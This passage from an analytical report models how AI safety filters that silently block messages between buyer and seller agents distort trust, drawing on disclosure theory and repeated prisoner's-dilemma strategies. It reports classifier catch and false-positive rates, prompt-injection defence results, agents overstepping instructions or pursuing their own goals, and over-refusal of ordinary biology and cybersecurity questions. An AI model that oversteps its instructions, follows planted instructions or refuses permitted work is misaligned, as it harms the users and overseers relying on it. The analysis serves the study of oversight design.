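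The top row needs a correction, because a flag rate of 0.05% covers every query the classifier stopped, harmful or not. If 1% of that traffic had been hostile and the classifier had caught 90% of the hostile messages, the flag rate would have been at least 0.9%. At that catch rate, hostile messages must have been rarer than about 1 in 1,800. If they were 1 in 5,000, only 36% of notices would follow a hostile message. The 95% figure applies only when the filter is very precise and hostile messages from sellers are fairly common.

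Varying the false-positive rate while holding the catch rate at 90% is also artificial. Operators usually trade one against the other, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than its earlier models. A more cautious filter stops more harm, but its notices are weaker evidence about the seller. In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the fast first stage missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower second stage raised misses to 17% and cut false positives to 0.4%. With those rates in the example, 10% of the messages blocked by the first stage alone would be hostile, compared with 69% of those blocked by the full system.

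The illustrative 90% is otherwise realistic. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier stopped 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Sharma and colleagues' model blocked 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards when guarded by classifiers, but only 14% without them.

### Averages that mislead

A buyer's agent that knew the average block rate could still be badly wrong about one message. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that one outside evaluator found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A filter that stops almost everything on a topic stops hostile and ordinary messages alike, so a notice from it would leave the probability of a hostile attempt at its starting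 value of about 1% (leaving out the rounds in which the seller withheld). Both measured rates predate the August update.

How much a refusal reveals also depends on which model the seller uses. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with genetic or protein sequences that were either toxins or harmless. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, a ratio of 2.2. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences, a ratio of 11.5. Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. The models themselves refused, with no separate filter blocking them, so these refusals would count as withholding, but the arithmetic is the same. Starting from odds of 1 to 94, a refusal by Sonnet 5 would raise the probability of something hazardous to about 2%, and one by Opus 4.8 would raise it to about 11%.

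A counterpart may be unable to use even the rates that a filter's developer reports. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence that refers many messages to a human reviewer. If referrals count as blocks, the defence stopped 94.77% of malicious records and 11.70% of harmless ones. If only outright denials count, it stopped 0.80% and 1.51% in the same run. Learning that a message was either referred or denied is therefore evidence of an attack, while learning that it was denied outright is weak evidence against one. A buyer's agent told only that "the filter stopped this message" would not know which pair of rates to use.

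### What the filter may have caught

A filter can be right to stop a message that nobody meant as an attack, a case the example omits by dividing messages into hostile and ordinary. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent may take a dangerous action: it oversteps what the user asked for, makes an honest mistake, follows instructions an outsider planted in what it reads, or pursues goals of its own. The company tuned its classifier mainly for the first two. A correct block on a supplier's agent may mean only that the agent was about to attach another customer's price list. The buyer would be wrong to treat that as an attack on itself, though it might hesitate to trust the supplier with its own forecasts.

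The buyer's own message may have caused the block. Cunningham and colleagues' filter judges an output together with the input that prompted it, because attackers can disguise an answer to look harmless on its own. If the paint maker's agent had described its plans for the acetone in a way that resembled a dangerous recipe, an innocent reply could have triggered the filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, in its version for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A third party's web page could therefore trigger a block that neither trader caused.

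The buyer's agent can check one of these possibilities by rereading its own request. If that request might look dangerous, the agent should treat a notice as weaker evidence of a hostile seller. A notice that named the classifier would also help. The same Anthropic page lists biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and the development of frontier language models as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. It doesn't give the rates, but a block in one of these categories is probably stronger evidence than a block for cybersecurity.

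Disclosing blocks can affect the false-positive rate. Anthropic first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, then reversed the decision. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. By that reasoning, a marketplace that switched from silent drops to notices might also have to change its filter, and the buyer could no longer rely on the rates it had learned before the switch.

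### Why silence looks like bad news

So far, the seller has withheld 5% of the time regardless of what the buyer would conclude. But a seller that chooses when to stay silent will probably take that into account. Economists have studied this problem for firms that decide whether to publish information about themselves.

The basic result, which economists call unravelling, comes from separate papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises it, if disclosure costs nothing and the audience knows that the sender has the information, the audience's scepticism about silence leads every type of sender except the worst to disclose.

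Suppose every acetone supplier has a certificate with a purity score, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer pays according to the score it expects. If no supplier shows its certificate, the buyer expects 50, so suppliers above 50 gain by showing theirs. The buyer knows this and expects only 25 from a supplier that stays silent, so those above 25 show their certificates too. The same reasoning repeats at 12.5 and below until only a supplier with a score of 0 has no reason to show its certificate.

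The argument fails if a supplier might have had no choice but to stay silent. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails in such models because the sender can't prove that it has nothing to disclose. Managers with good news publish it, while those with bad news stay silent and benefit because investors can't rule out that they know nothing.

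To see how much cover a filter could provide, let it stop a certificate with probability q, whatever the score. Measure scores from 0 to 1, and let t be the cut-off below which suppliers choose to stay silent. A blocked supplier has an average score of ½ and a withholding supplier has an average of t/2. After silence, the buyer therefore expects:

[q × ½ + (1 − q) × t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × t]

A supplier exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, so this expression has to equal t. Solving for t gives:

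t = √q ÷ (1 + √q)

If the filter stops 1% of certificates, t is about 0.09, so the worst 9% of suppliers stay silent by choice. With the blocks included, the buyer meets silence 10% of the time, and the filter causes only a tenth of it. At a block rate of 4%, silence rises to 20%, and the filter causes a fifth of it. Even rare blocks can therefore hide a good deal of withholding. The fixed 5% in the earlier example may be too low where suppliers benefit from withholding, and installing a silent filter could raise it.

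In this model, reliable block notices would let a blocked supplier prove that it was blocked, whereas Dye's uninformed manager cannot prove that he is uninformed. The buyer could then treat silence without a notice as the supplier's choice, and the unravelling argument would apply again.

### How far a filter fits the theory

The biggest mismatch with Dye's model is that filters respond to content, while in the model, whether the manager has information is unrelated to whether the news is good. A filter that works properly stops bad messages more often than good ones, so being blocked is itself bad news, and a seller who withholds information benefits less from being mistaken for a blocked one than the formula suggests. A badly calibrated filter can have the opposite effect. The chemistry classifier in the solvent trade reacts to purity, among other things, so it might stop the best suppliers'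 certificates most often, which would make a supplier's silence a better sign than Dye's model implies.

A second difference is what the sender knows. Dye's manager knows whether there is anything to publish. A seller's agent behind a silent filter may have a log that shows its quote as sent. It did not choose to be silent and would not know it had anything to explain. To the buyer, its silence looks the same as an uninformed manager's, but the agent cannot adjust its behaviour to how the buyer interprets that silence.

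The theory also assumes that disclosures are believable. Dye (1986) acknowledges in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. A signed purity certificate comes close to meeting that condition, but a language model's statement that stocks are low does not unless someone checks it. If a supplier can lie, it does not have to choose between honestly disclosing a low score and staying silent, so the reasoning that makes silence suspicious does not apply.

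A variant of the theory is closer to the case of a block notice. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models a firm that fails to prove its information because it spends too little on verification. Investors still see what it spent, so they learn that it tried to disclose something but not what the information was. For firms that may lack information, the paper constructs an equilibrium in which none withholds strategically, so firms disclose more than in Dye's model. A block notice similarly shows that the seller's agent tried to send something. The parallel is imperfect because a hostile seller also tries to send something, whereas the firms in the model have no reason to attack their investors.

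A buyer that doesn't know a filter exists will reason like the buyers in Grossman and Milgrom's models, treating every silence from a seller that could have answered as the worst case, including silences caused by the filter. So even a general announcement that a marketplace filters messages, with no notice of individual blocks, would make the buyer's inference more accurate.

### Late or never

All of this assumes that the buyer's agent knows the message isn't coming. If delays have no firm upper limit, the agent can only guess, because however long it waits, it can't tell whether a missing quote is late or lost.

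Engineers call software that makes this guess a failure detector. It can mistakenly give up on a sender that is only slow, or keep waiting for one that has stopped. A shorter deadline makes the first mistake more common, and a longer one makes the buyer wait longer when the sender has stopped.

If the agent knows how delays are usually distributed, it can at least calculate the odds that a message is still coming. In the example, 92.2% of rounds eventually produce a message and 7.8% never do. Suppose that half of the messages still on their way arrive in each further minute. After five minutes of silence, there is a 27% chance that the message is just late. After ten minutes, the chance is about 1%, and it never reaches zero. The other causes keep the same proportions to one another however long the buyer waits, with withholding accounting for 64% of the cases in which no message will come.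 Waiting longer therefore helps the buyer decide when to give up, but doesn't help it tell which of these causes is responsible.

Safety systems can make delays much less predictable, because an agent may answer after a retry, after a person becomes available, or not at all. The defence that passes messages to human reviewers referred 68.5% of all traffic in its test. When its classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and lets it try a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and asks a person, or ends the process if it is running unattended. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring can pause or terminate an agent's activity and may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

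Even a small number of reviewed messages can change the calculation considerably. Suppose that 1 round in 100 produces a message that goes to a reviewer, who releases half of the remaining queue each hour. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that the message is only late is 11% instead of 1%, and after an hour it is still 6%. A buyer's agent that had learned its deadline from unreviewed messages would give up too early on messages that a filter had delayed.

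A follow-up message can rule out some causes of silence. If the seller's agent answers a harmless question, its software and the network are working. Repeating the request for the quote makes ordinary message loss an unlikely explanation, since the chance of losing two messages in a row is only 1 in 10,000. If a withholding seller withholds again and the filter gives the same verdict on the same text, a second silence in the example is due to withholding 73% of the time, a blocked hostile message 13% and a blocked ordinary one 14%. The buyer is therefore hardly closer to knowing whether the seller chose not to answer or the filter blocked a message.

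### What repeated silences can reveal

Small error rates add up over a long relationship. In the example, an ordinary message fails to arrive about 2% of the time because it is blocked or lost. A seller that quotes every week and never withholds a quote has a 65% chance of at least one unexplained silence in a year. Real agents may be blocked as often or more often. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode, included a block. If all those blocks were mistaken and the 0.4% rate applied, an average of about 26 checked actions per session would produce that figure.

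A longer record lets the buyer estimate how often a seller goes silent. In 1,000 rounds of the example, the estimate would usually be within about 1.7 percentage points of the true 7.8%. But this rate combines all causes of silence. However long the record, the buyer can't use it to distinguish the example's seller, which withholds 5% of the time behind a filter with a 1% false-positive rate, from a seller that never withholds but has a filter with a 6% false-positive rate, because both go silent equally often.

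To do that, the buyer needs something that affects blocks and choices differently. Several comparisons might help:

- If silences cluster around hazardous chemicals, the filter is a likely cause. If they cluster when prices are rising and a firm quote would be costly, withholding is more likely.
- If other sellers that use the same filter go silent on the same requests, their shared filter is a better explanation than a shared decision to withhold.
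- If the filter's operator changes its settings, silences caused by mistaken blocks should change too, while choices to withhold may not.

The last comparison can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose an update cut false positives by 85%, the same reduction Anthropic reported in biology-related blocks for Fable 5 in August 2026, and left the catch rate unchanged. The seller that never withholds would go silent in 2.8% of rounds instead of 7.8%. The rate for the seller that withholds 5% of the time would fall only to 7.0%. However, the buyer would have to know when the update happened, and could no longer use its old estimate of the block rate afterwards.

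A strategic seller can also make the comparisons unreliable. If it knows that the buyer excuses silences about hazardous chemicals, it can withhold information only on those orders. The irregular refusals described earlier, in which a model answered two of three similar medical cases, make this easier, because the buyer can't check whether the filter would have stopped a particular quote.

How strongly repeated silence suggests bad faith depends on whether the rounds are independent. Suppose one seller never sends anything hostile but withholds 20% of the time, and another sends only ordinary messages. The first goes silent in about 22% of rounds and the second in about 2%. If the rounds are independent, one silence multiplies the odds of facing the first seller by about 11, and two multiply them by about 118. Each quote that arrives multiplies the odds by 0.8, so it takes about eleven quotes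 to cancel one silence. But if the paint maker orders the same acetone every week and the filter always objects to the same wording, ten silences are the same block repeated and carry little more information than the first.

Later events can occasionally reveal that someone chose to withhold information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then publish information showing that the news is less bad than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. Likewise, if the paint maker hears that acetone prices have jumped by a third, and a supplier that had been silent promptly quotes a rise of a tenth, the supplier probably had its price all along. But when messages pass through a filter, this doesn't prove that the supplier withheld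 the price, because it may have sent the same quote a week earlier in words that the filter blocked.

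## How unexplained blocks damage repeated cooperation, and what notices restore

A buyer's agent that can't tell what caused a silence still has to decide whether to disclose its forecast next week. If it withholds the forecast, the seller's agent must also respond to an unexplained silence. One block can therefore affect many later rounds in which the filter stops nothing. The damage depends on how each side responds to a missing message and on who learns that a filter caused it.

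### Tit-for-tat under a filter

The best-known strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It became famous through computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Herrera and Kydd (2023) point out in *Don't Look Back in Anger* that Axelrod at first assumed nobody made mistakes.

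Suppose both traders use tit-for-tat and the filter stops the seller's quote in week 2. In week 3, the buyer withholds its forecast, but the seller sends a quote because it received a forecast in week 2. In week 4, the seller withholds its quote because the forecast was missing, and the buyer sends a forecast because the quote arrived. They alternate like this until the filter stops another message. Neither side receives anything that week, so both withhold every week after that.

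An original calculation shows how long this takes if each side has a filter that blocks 5% of its messages, independently of the other:

- While both sides are trying to cooperate, both messages get through with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. The first block therefore takes 1 ÷ 0.0975 = 10.3 rounds on average.
- In 97.4% of cases, this block affects only one side and the alternation begins. In the other 2.6%, the filters stop both messages in the same round and permanent defection begins at once.
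- During the alternation only one side sends in each round, so the next block takes 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 rounds on average.
- The total is 10.3 + 0.974 × 20, or about 30 rounds.

For weekly traders, that is about seven months. At a block rate of 1% it takes about 150 rounds, and at 10% about 15. If only the seller has a filter, a 5% block rate ends cooperation after about 59 rounds. With the earlier values of b = 3 and c = 1, a full exchange is worth 2 to each side. Alternation cuts this to an average of 1, and permanent defection cuts it to 0.

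The trap closes because a filter errs in only one direction, since it can block a quote but can't create one. Much of the research on noisy cooperation uses errors that go both ways. In the games studied in *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), for example, any intended move has a 1/8 probability of turning into its opposite.

Two-way errors can get tit-for-tat players out of mutual defection, because a player that means to defect will sometimes cooperate by accident. At an error rate of 5% in each direction, one of two defecting players does so after about 10 rounds on average, and in the long run each cooperates half the time. With a filter, they never cooperate again. Herrera and Kydd credit accidental cooperation for tit-for-tat's victory in a tournament that Axelrod ran with two-way errors. The simulations in Signorino (1996), *Simulating International Cooperation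 under Uncertainty*, show the same contrast. Errors towards defection set off retaliation or permanent defection, while errors towards cooperation can end the defection, though they also expose forgiving players to exploitation. Tit-for-tat's good record under two-way errors is therefore a poor guide to how it performs with a filter.

### What permanent punishment requires

A harsher strategy is grim punishment, in which a player cooperates until the first offence and then defects forever. It is useful for measuring the value of a notice because no threat is stronger. If grim punishment can't make it worthwhile to send a message that lowers the sender's immediate payoff, a shorter period of mutual defection after the same offences can't either.

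The conditions and payoffs below are original calculations. In each round, each side sends a message, which lowers its own payoff by c even if the filter stops the message. The message arrives with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the block rate, and adds b to the other side's payoff. The discount factor δ is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to one now. It can also represent the chance that trading continues for another round, so δ = 0.875 fits a relationship expected to last eight rounds.

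Suppose first that every block produces a true notice and both sides excuse it. A side that always sends gets b(1 − ε) − c per round for as long as the relationship lasts. A side that withholds saves c and gets b(1 − ε) once, then nothing. Sending is at least as good if:

[b(1 − ε) − c] ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ b(1 − ε)

This simplifies to:

δ ≥ c ÷ (b(1 − ε))

Now suppose there are no notices. Both sides see every missing message but not its cause, so any missing message has to count as an offence. Cooperation lasts into the next round only if both messages arrive, which has probability (1 − ε)². The value V of cooperating is then:

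V = b(1 − ε) − c + δ(1 − ε)²V

Withholding still gives b(1 − ε) once and then nothing. Setting V to be at least that much gives:

δ ≥ c ÷ (b(1 − ε)³)

Suppose the sender's cost rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because volatile acetone prices make a firm quote riskier to give. With b = 3, c = 2 and a block rate of 10%, δ must be at least 0.74 with notices and 0.91 without. At δ = 0.875, grim punishment therefore sustains cooperation only if the filter's operator discloses blocks. However patient the traders are, it fails above a block rate of about 12.6% without notices and above 33% with them.

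These results depend on the cost of cooperating and on when the sender pays it. With the original cost of 1, the thresholds at a 10% block rate are only 0.37 and 0.46, so patient traders would cooperate with or without notices. If the sender pays only when honouring the quote, a blocked sender doesn't pay, and with c = 2 the thresholds fall to 0.67 and 0.82, so cooperation at δ = 0.875 would survive without notices.

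Even where cooperation is possible with or without notices, notices can make it worth much more. With a block rate of 5% and δ = 0.9, each side would average 1 per round without a filter, and 0.85 with a filter and true notices, since some messages still don't arrive. With a filter but no notices, the average is about 0.45, because the first block ends the relationship. (These averages, like the ones below, give later rounds less weight according to δ.) Notices prevent this further loss of 0.40, but they can't recover the 0.15 lost to the filter itself.

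Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive a loss of the same form for public signals that are wrong 10% of the time in either direction. At δ = 0.9, players using grim punishment earn 37% of what they would earn from uninterrupted cooperation.

### Punishing a seller that everyone knows is innocent

If grim punishment works without notices, nobody withholds quotes, so both sides can infer that a missing quote was blocked. The buyer still has to punish the seller, because otherwise the seller could withhold the next quote and expect to be forgiven.

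*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or just that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price and start a price war whenever the market price falls below it. In equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its own strategy, none of them cheats, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They still fight the price war, because cheating would be profitable without it.

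In this setting, even a buyer that could perfectly infer the cause of a silence would still punish the seller, because it would draw the same conclusion about a seller that had secretly withheld its quote. A true notice helps because a seller that withheld its quote would not have one.

Rand and colleagues reach a similar result with two-way errors. They use the same benefit-to-cost ratio as the example (1.5), the same δ (7/8) and an error rate of 1/8. If players see only outcomes, the only equilibrium is for both to always defect. If they also see what the other player intended, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and the best strategies ignore outcomes.

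A block notice gives less information than Rand and colleagues' players had, because a hostile message can also trigger one. The threshold of 0.74 assumes that every blocked message was honest, but in the earlier one-round example, 49% of notices followed a hostile message. A buyer that sometimes treats a notice as evidence of an attack will lose part of the benefit of notices.

### Remedies that need no notice

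Traders can limit the damage without learning the cause of a silence, at the price of making withholding cheaper or spending time in conflict.

Green and Porter's price wars are punishments that end after a fixed time. A war must last long enough for the risk of starting one to outweigh the profit from cheating. In one illustration, the price has a 2.5% chance of triggering a war in any normal week and each war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American rail freight cartel in the 1880s.

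In the solvent trade, with b = 3, c = 2, a 5% block rate and δ = 0.9, five rounds of mutual withholding after any missing message are just enough to deter cheating. Each side then averages 0.63 per round, compared with 0.45 if withholding is permanent, even though honest traders spend about a third of their time punishing each other. At a 10% block rate and δ = 0.875, no length of punishment is enough. People may not use temporary punishment anyway. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes an experiment in which permanent price wars fitted behaviour better than temporary ones.

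Green and Porter's firms punish everyone because the market price doesn't show which firm might have cheated. Traders can see whose quote is missing, so they could target their punishment more narrowly. Cartel members can also restrict output a little less in normal times, which gives up some profit but reduces the need for price wars. Smaller orders might have a similar effect for traders by reducing what a side gains from withholding.

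A player using generous tit-for-tat forgives a missing message with a probability chosen in advance, and otherwise retaliates. Forgiving once can end a cycle of alternating retaliation. But the more often the buyer forgives, the less the seller loses by withholding.

The limit is simple to work out. If the seller sends a quote and it arrives, the buyer will certainly send its forecast next week. If no quote arrives, the buyer sends the forecast only with the forgiveness probability g. Both the quote and the forecast have to pass a filter, so sending pays if:

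δb(1 − ε)²(1 − g) ≥ c

With c = 2, a 5% block rate and δ = 0.9, the buyer can forgive at most 18% of missing quotes. If both sides forgive at that rate, each averages 0.74 per round, well above the result of temporary punishment. Forgiveness can also preserve some cooperation at a 10% block rate and δ = 0.875, where grim punishment fails without notices. In that case, each side can forgive at most 6% and the average payoff is 0.48, compared with 0.70 when true notices excuse blocks.

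At exactly these limits, though, a seller does equally well by sending or withholding a quote, and cooperation depends on that indifference. The buyer also needs a good estimate of the block rate. At δ = 0.875, a buyer that assumed a 5% rate would forgive 16% of missing quotes. If the true rate were 10%, that would be so generous that the seller would do best never to send anything.

A player using **tit-for-two-tats** retaliates only after two missing messages in a row. At a 5% block rate, the first retaliation comes after about 211 rounds on average, or four years of weekly trading. But a seller can withhold every second quote without being punished. With b = 3, c = 2 and no blocks, that seller would gain an average of 2 per round while the buyer lost 0.5.

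Herrera and Kydd's tournament shows the same weakness. Players scored 5 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, with a 10% chance of an execution error and a 10% chance of a perception error. A player that alternated between cooperating and defecting scored 4.28 against tit-for-two-tats, which scored 2.93.

The 211-round figure also assumes that blocks are independent. If the same weekly quote keeps triggering the filter, the second block comes a week after the first. A forgiving strategy then gives little protection unless the supplier changes the text, which it has no reason to do if it doesn't know about the block.

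### Apologising for a block

Contrite tit-for-tat repairs the damage faster by making the blocked side accept one round of punishment. Each player tracks both sides' standing, which starts good. Cooperating puts a player in good standing for the next round. Defecting puts a player in bad standing, unless only the other side was in bad standing at the time, which makes the defection fair punishment. A player cooperates unless the other side alone is in bad standing.

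When the filter stops the seller's quote in week 2, the seller enters bad standing. In week 3, the seller sends another quote while the buyer withholds its forecast. Sending the quote restores the seller's good standing, and the seller doesn't retaliate because the buyer's defection was a fair punishment. Both sides cooperate again in week 4.

| Strategy | Trader | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
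|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Seller | Blocked | Sends | Withholds | Sends | Withholds |
| Tit-for-tat | Buyer | Sends | Withholds | Sends | Withholds | Sends |
| Contrite, seller knows of the block | Seller | Blocked | Sends | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Contrite, seller knows of the block | Buyer | Sends | Withholds | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Contrite, seller does not know | Seller | Blocked | Sends | Withholds | Sends | Withholds |
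| Contrite, seller does not know | Buyer | Sends | Withholds | Sends | Withholds | Sends |

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition as remedies for execution errors. Both worked well, but according to Herrera and Kydd, contrition did better once errors exceeded 1%. Wu and Axelrod also considered Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever the last payoff was low, and found it less robust. A Pavlov player cooperates every second round against a partner that always defects, and loses each time it does.

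Contrition works well when a filter blocks messages, because the buyer doesn't have to learn why the seller was silent or believe its explanation. The seller makes up for its missing quote by sending one while getting nothing back. With b = 3, c = 2, a 5% block rate and δ = 0.9, a seller that deliberately withheld a quote would lose more in the following rounds than it saved, so the strategy still deters defection.

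The bottom rows of the table show how this breaks down when nobody tells the seller about the block. The seller still counts itself in good standing, so it treats the buyer's retaliation in week 3 as unprovoked and punishes the buyer in week 4. The buyer treats that punishment as unprovoked too. Since each side treats the other as at fault, the moves are the same as under ordinary tit-for-tat. In Herrera and Kydd's tournament, two contrite players averaged 2.17, barely above the score of 2 for mutual defection.

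Notifying the seller can therefore matter as much as notifying the buyer. Contrition can work if the seller's software passes the provider's stop reason to its agent. It fails if the software discards the reason, or if an outgoing network filter blocks the quote after the agent has logged it as sent. The same problem occurs when the network loses a quote.

Herrera and Kydd designed another strategy, also called Don't Look Back in Anger, for sides that disagree about who started a feud. A player using this strategy normally retaliates after being exploited. But if the player gained at the other side's expense in one round and lost in the next, it treats the pattern as a feud and cooperates. In the solvent trade, the buyer would gain in week 3 and lose in week 4, so it would send its forecast in week 5 and end the dispute without knowing that a filter had acted.

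This strategy became the most common in Herrera and Kydd's tournament when each kind of error had a 10% chance of occurring, and two players using it averaged 3.89. Against an opponent that always defected, it averaged 1.67, because it kept trying to restore cooperation. A tit-for-two-tats player averaged 1.99 against the same opponent.

The next table compares the remedies in the solvent trade. The figures are again original calculations, with b = 3, c = 2, a 5% block rate and δ = 0.9.

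| Response to a missing message | What the traders must know | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse it after a true notice, otherwise punish forever | The recipient knows that a filter acted | 0.85 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Only what each receives | 0.85 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | The sender knows that its message did not arrive | 0.82 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 18% | Only what each receives, and the block rate | 0.74 |
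| Five rounds of mutual withholding | Both know that a message is missing | 0.63 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | Only what each receives | 0.59 |
| Grim punishment | Both know that a message is missing | 0.45 |

The figure for tit-for-two-tats holds only if neither side exploits it by withholding every second message. Among the strategies that discourage exploitation, contrition comes within 0.03 of full disclosure. If the sender reliably learns of its own blocks and both sides know the strategy, a notice to the recipient adds little in this example. It adds much more if the recipient responds more harshly to silence, or if the sender's agent never learns of the block.

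### When each side sees something different

Temporary and grim punishment both require the two sides to agree on when punishment has begun. In Green and Porter's model, the firms all watch the same market price, so they start and end a price war together. If a filter stops a quote without telling the seller, only the buyer knows that anything is missing. Economists call this private monitoring. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes its difficulty to the players' lack of common information.

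Aoyagi and colleagues explain why this undermines punishment. Suppose the buyer is confident that the seller always cooperates until it sees an offence. When a quote goes missing, the buyer can infer that the filter stopped it and that the seller still thinks nothing is wrong. If the buyer retaliates, the seller will see an offence and begin to punish, so the buyer should ignore the missing quote and let trade continue. But a seller that expects this can withhold quotes whenever it likes.

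In the example with a 5% block rate and δ = 0.9, a buyer that has seen one silence can expect future payoffs totalling about 4.4 if it ignores the silence and about 2.7 if it begins grim punishment. The threat of punishment therefore isn't credible, although it works at these values when both sides know that a message is missing.

No equilibrium can therefore have both sides cooperating for certain and retaliating after a single silence. Theorists have found two ways around this, both involving chance. In one, each player starts by choosing at random between grim punishment and constant defection. A silence is then informative, because the other side might be a defector. In the other, each player forgives at a rate that makes the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so neither has to guess what the other has seen. Generous tit-for-tat at its 18% limit is an example.

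A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs, including those from cooperation. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2022) proves one for almost all two-player games with private monitoring, without any communication, provided that each player's signals can take enough different values. A buyer that sees only a quote or silence receives one of only two signals, which may be too few. The theorem also shows only that suitable strategies exist, not that two companies' agents would settle on them.

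Talking can make up for some of the missing information. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) proves a folk theorem for players who can exchange free, unverified public messages, as long as their signals are informative enough. Traders could do this by telling each other every week what they had received, though a filter might block that report too. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong any strategy can make players' incentives, given their patience and the precision of their signals. The limit applies to both public and private signals.

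### A notice that reaches only one side

If the seller's software receives the stop reason, the obvious remedy is to have the seller pass it on. In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a puzzle about this kind of arrangement, called the electronic mail game. One player learns a fact, and their computer automatically emails it to the other player's computer, which confirms receipt. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost.

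Here is a version for the solvent trade. After a missing quote, each side either guards itself, which is worth 0, or resumes full trade. If a filter stopped the quote and both resume, each gains 1. A side that resumes in any other circumstances loses 2. Withholding is a more common cause of silence than a block, only the seller knows which it was, and it sends a notice only after a block. The network loses 1% of messages. (The example leaves out any extra gain from exploiting a side that resumes.)

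A buyer that receives no notice should guard itself, because the seller probably withheld. Suppose a seller has sent a notice and received no confirmation. Either the notice got lost, which has probability 0.01, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So there is a 50.3% chance that the buyer never got the notice and will guard itself. Even if a buyer that got the notice would resume, the seller's expected payoff from resuming is 0.497 × 1 − 0.503 × 2, or about −0.51, so the seller should guard itself too.

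The buyer that received the notice but no reply to its confirmation is in the same position. Its confirmation probably got lost, though only by a slight margin, and in that case the seller will guard itself, so the buyer should do the same. The same reasoning applies to every further message, so both sides guard themselves even if ten confirmations have arrived and each is certain that a filter stopped the quote.

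This goes further than the case of the two generals described earlier, who attacked only if they were sure of each other. These traders would accept a modest risk, yet almost no amount of confirmation gets them to resume trading. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. But people rarely follow such a long chain of reasoning, and the result depends on the payoffs. If the gain from resuming together were more than about 1% larger than the loss from resuming alone, the seller's first step in the argument could fail.

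The buyer and seller each lack a reason to expect the other to act on the notice, and a mediator can provide one. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can then coordinate if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs involved. Suppose the marketplace sends each trader a separate copy of the notice, again with a 1% chance of loss. A trader that receives its copy knows there is a 99% chance that the other has one too. If it expects an informed partner to resume, resuming is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. With these payoffs, resuming is worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of the copies are lost. Both sides could still choose to guard themselves, so the marketplace would also have to make resuming the expected response to a notice.

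Contrite tit-for-tat works with a notice to the seller alone because the two sides don't have to take a risk at the same time. The seller sends its next quote while the buyer is still withholding, and the buyer resumes only after that quote arrives.

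## Experiments on revealing errors and intentions

The calculations so far assume that traders know the block rate and work out the best response to it, but people and language models often do neither. Experiments on repeated games show how players respond when a cooperative move fails, and how much it helps to tell them that the failure was an accident.

### Showing players what the other side intended

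The closest laboratory parallel to a block notice is the experiment by Rand and colleagues, whose equilibrium result came up earlier. In it, 338 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money at Harvard. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds. Players got a new partner after each game. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner either 3 or 8, for a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 or 4. The lower ratio matches the solvent trade with b = 3 and c = 2. The software labeled the moves A and B to avoid loaded words like "defect".

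There were three conditions, and each person played in only one:

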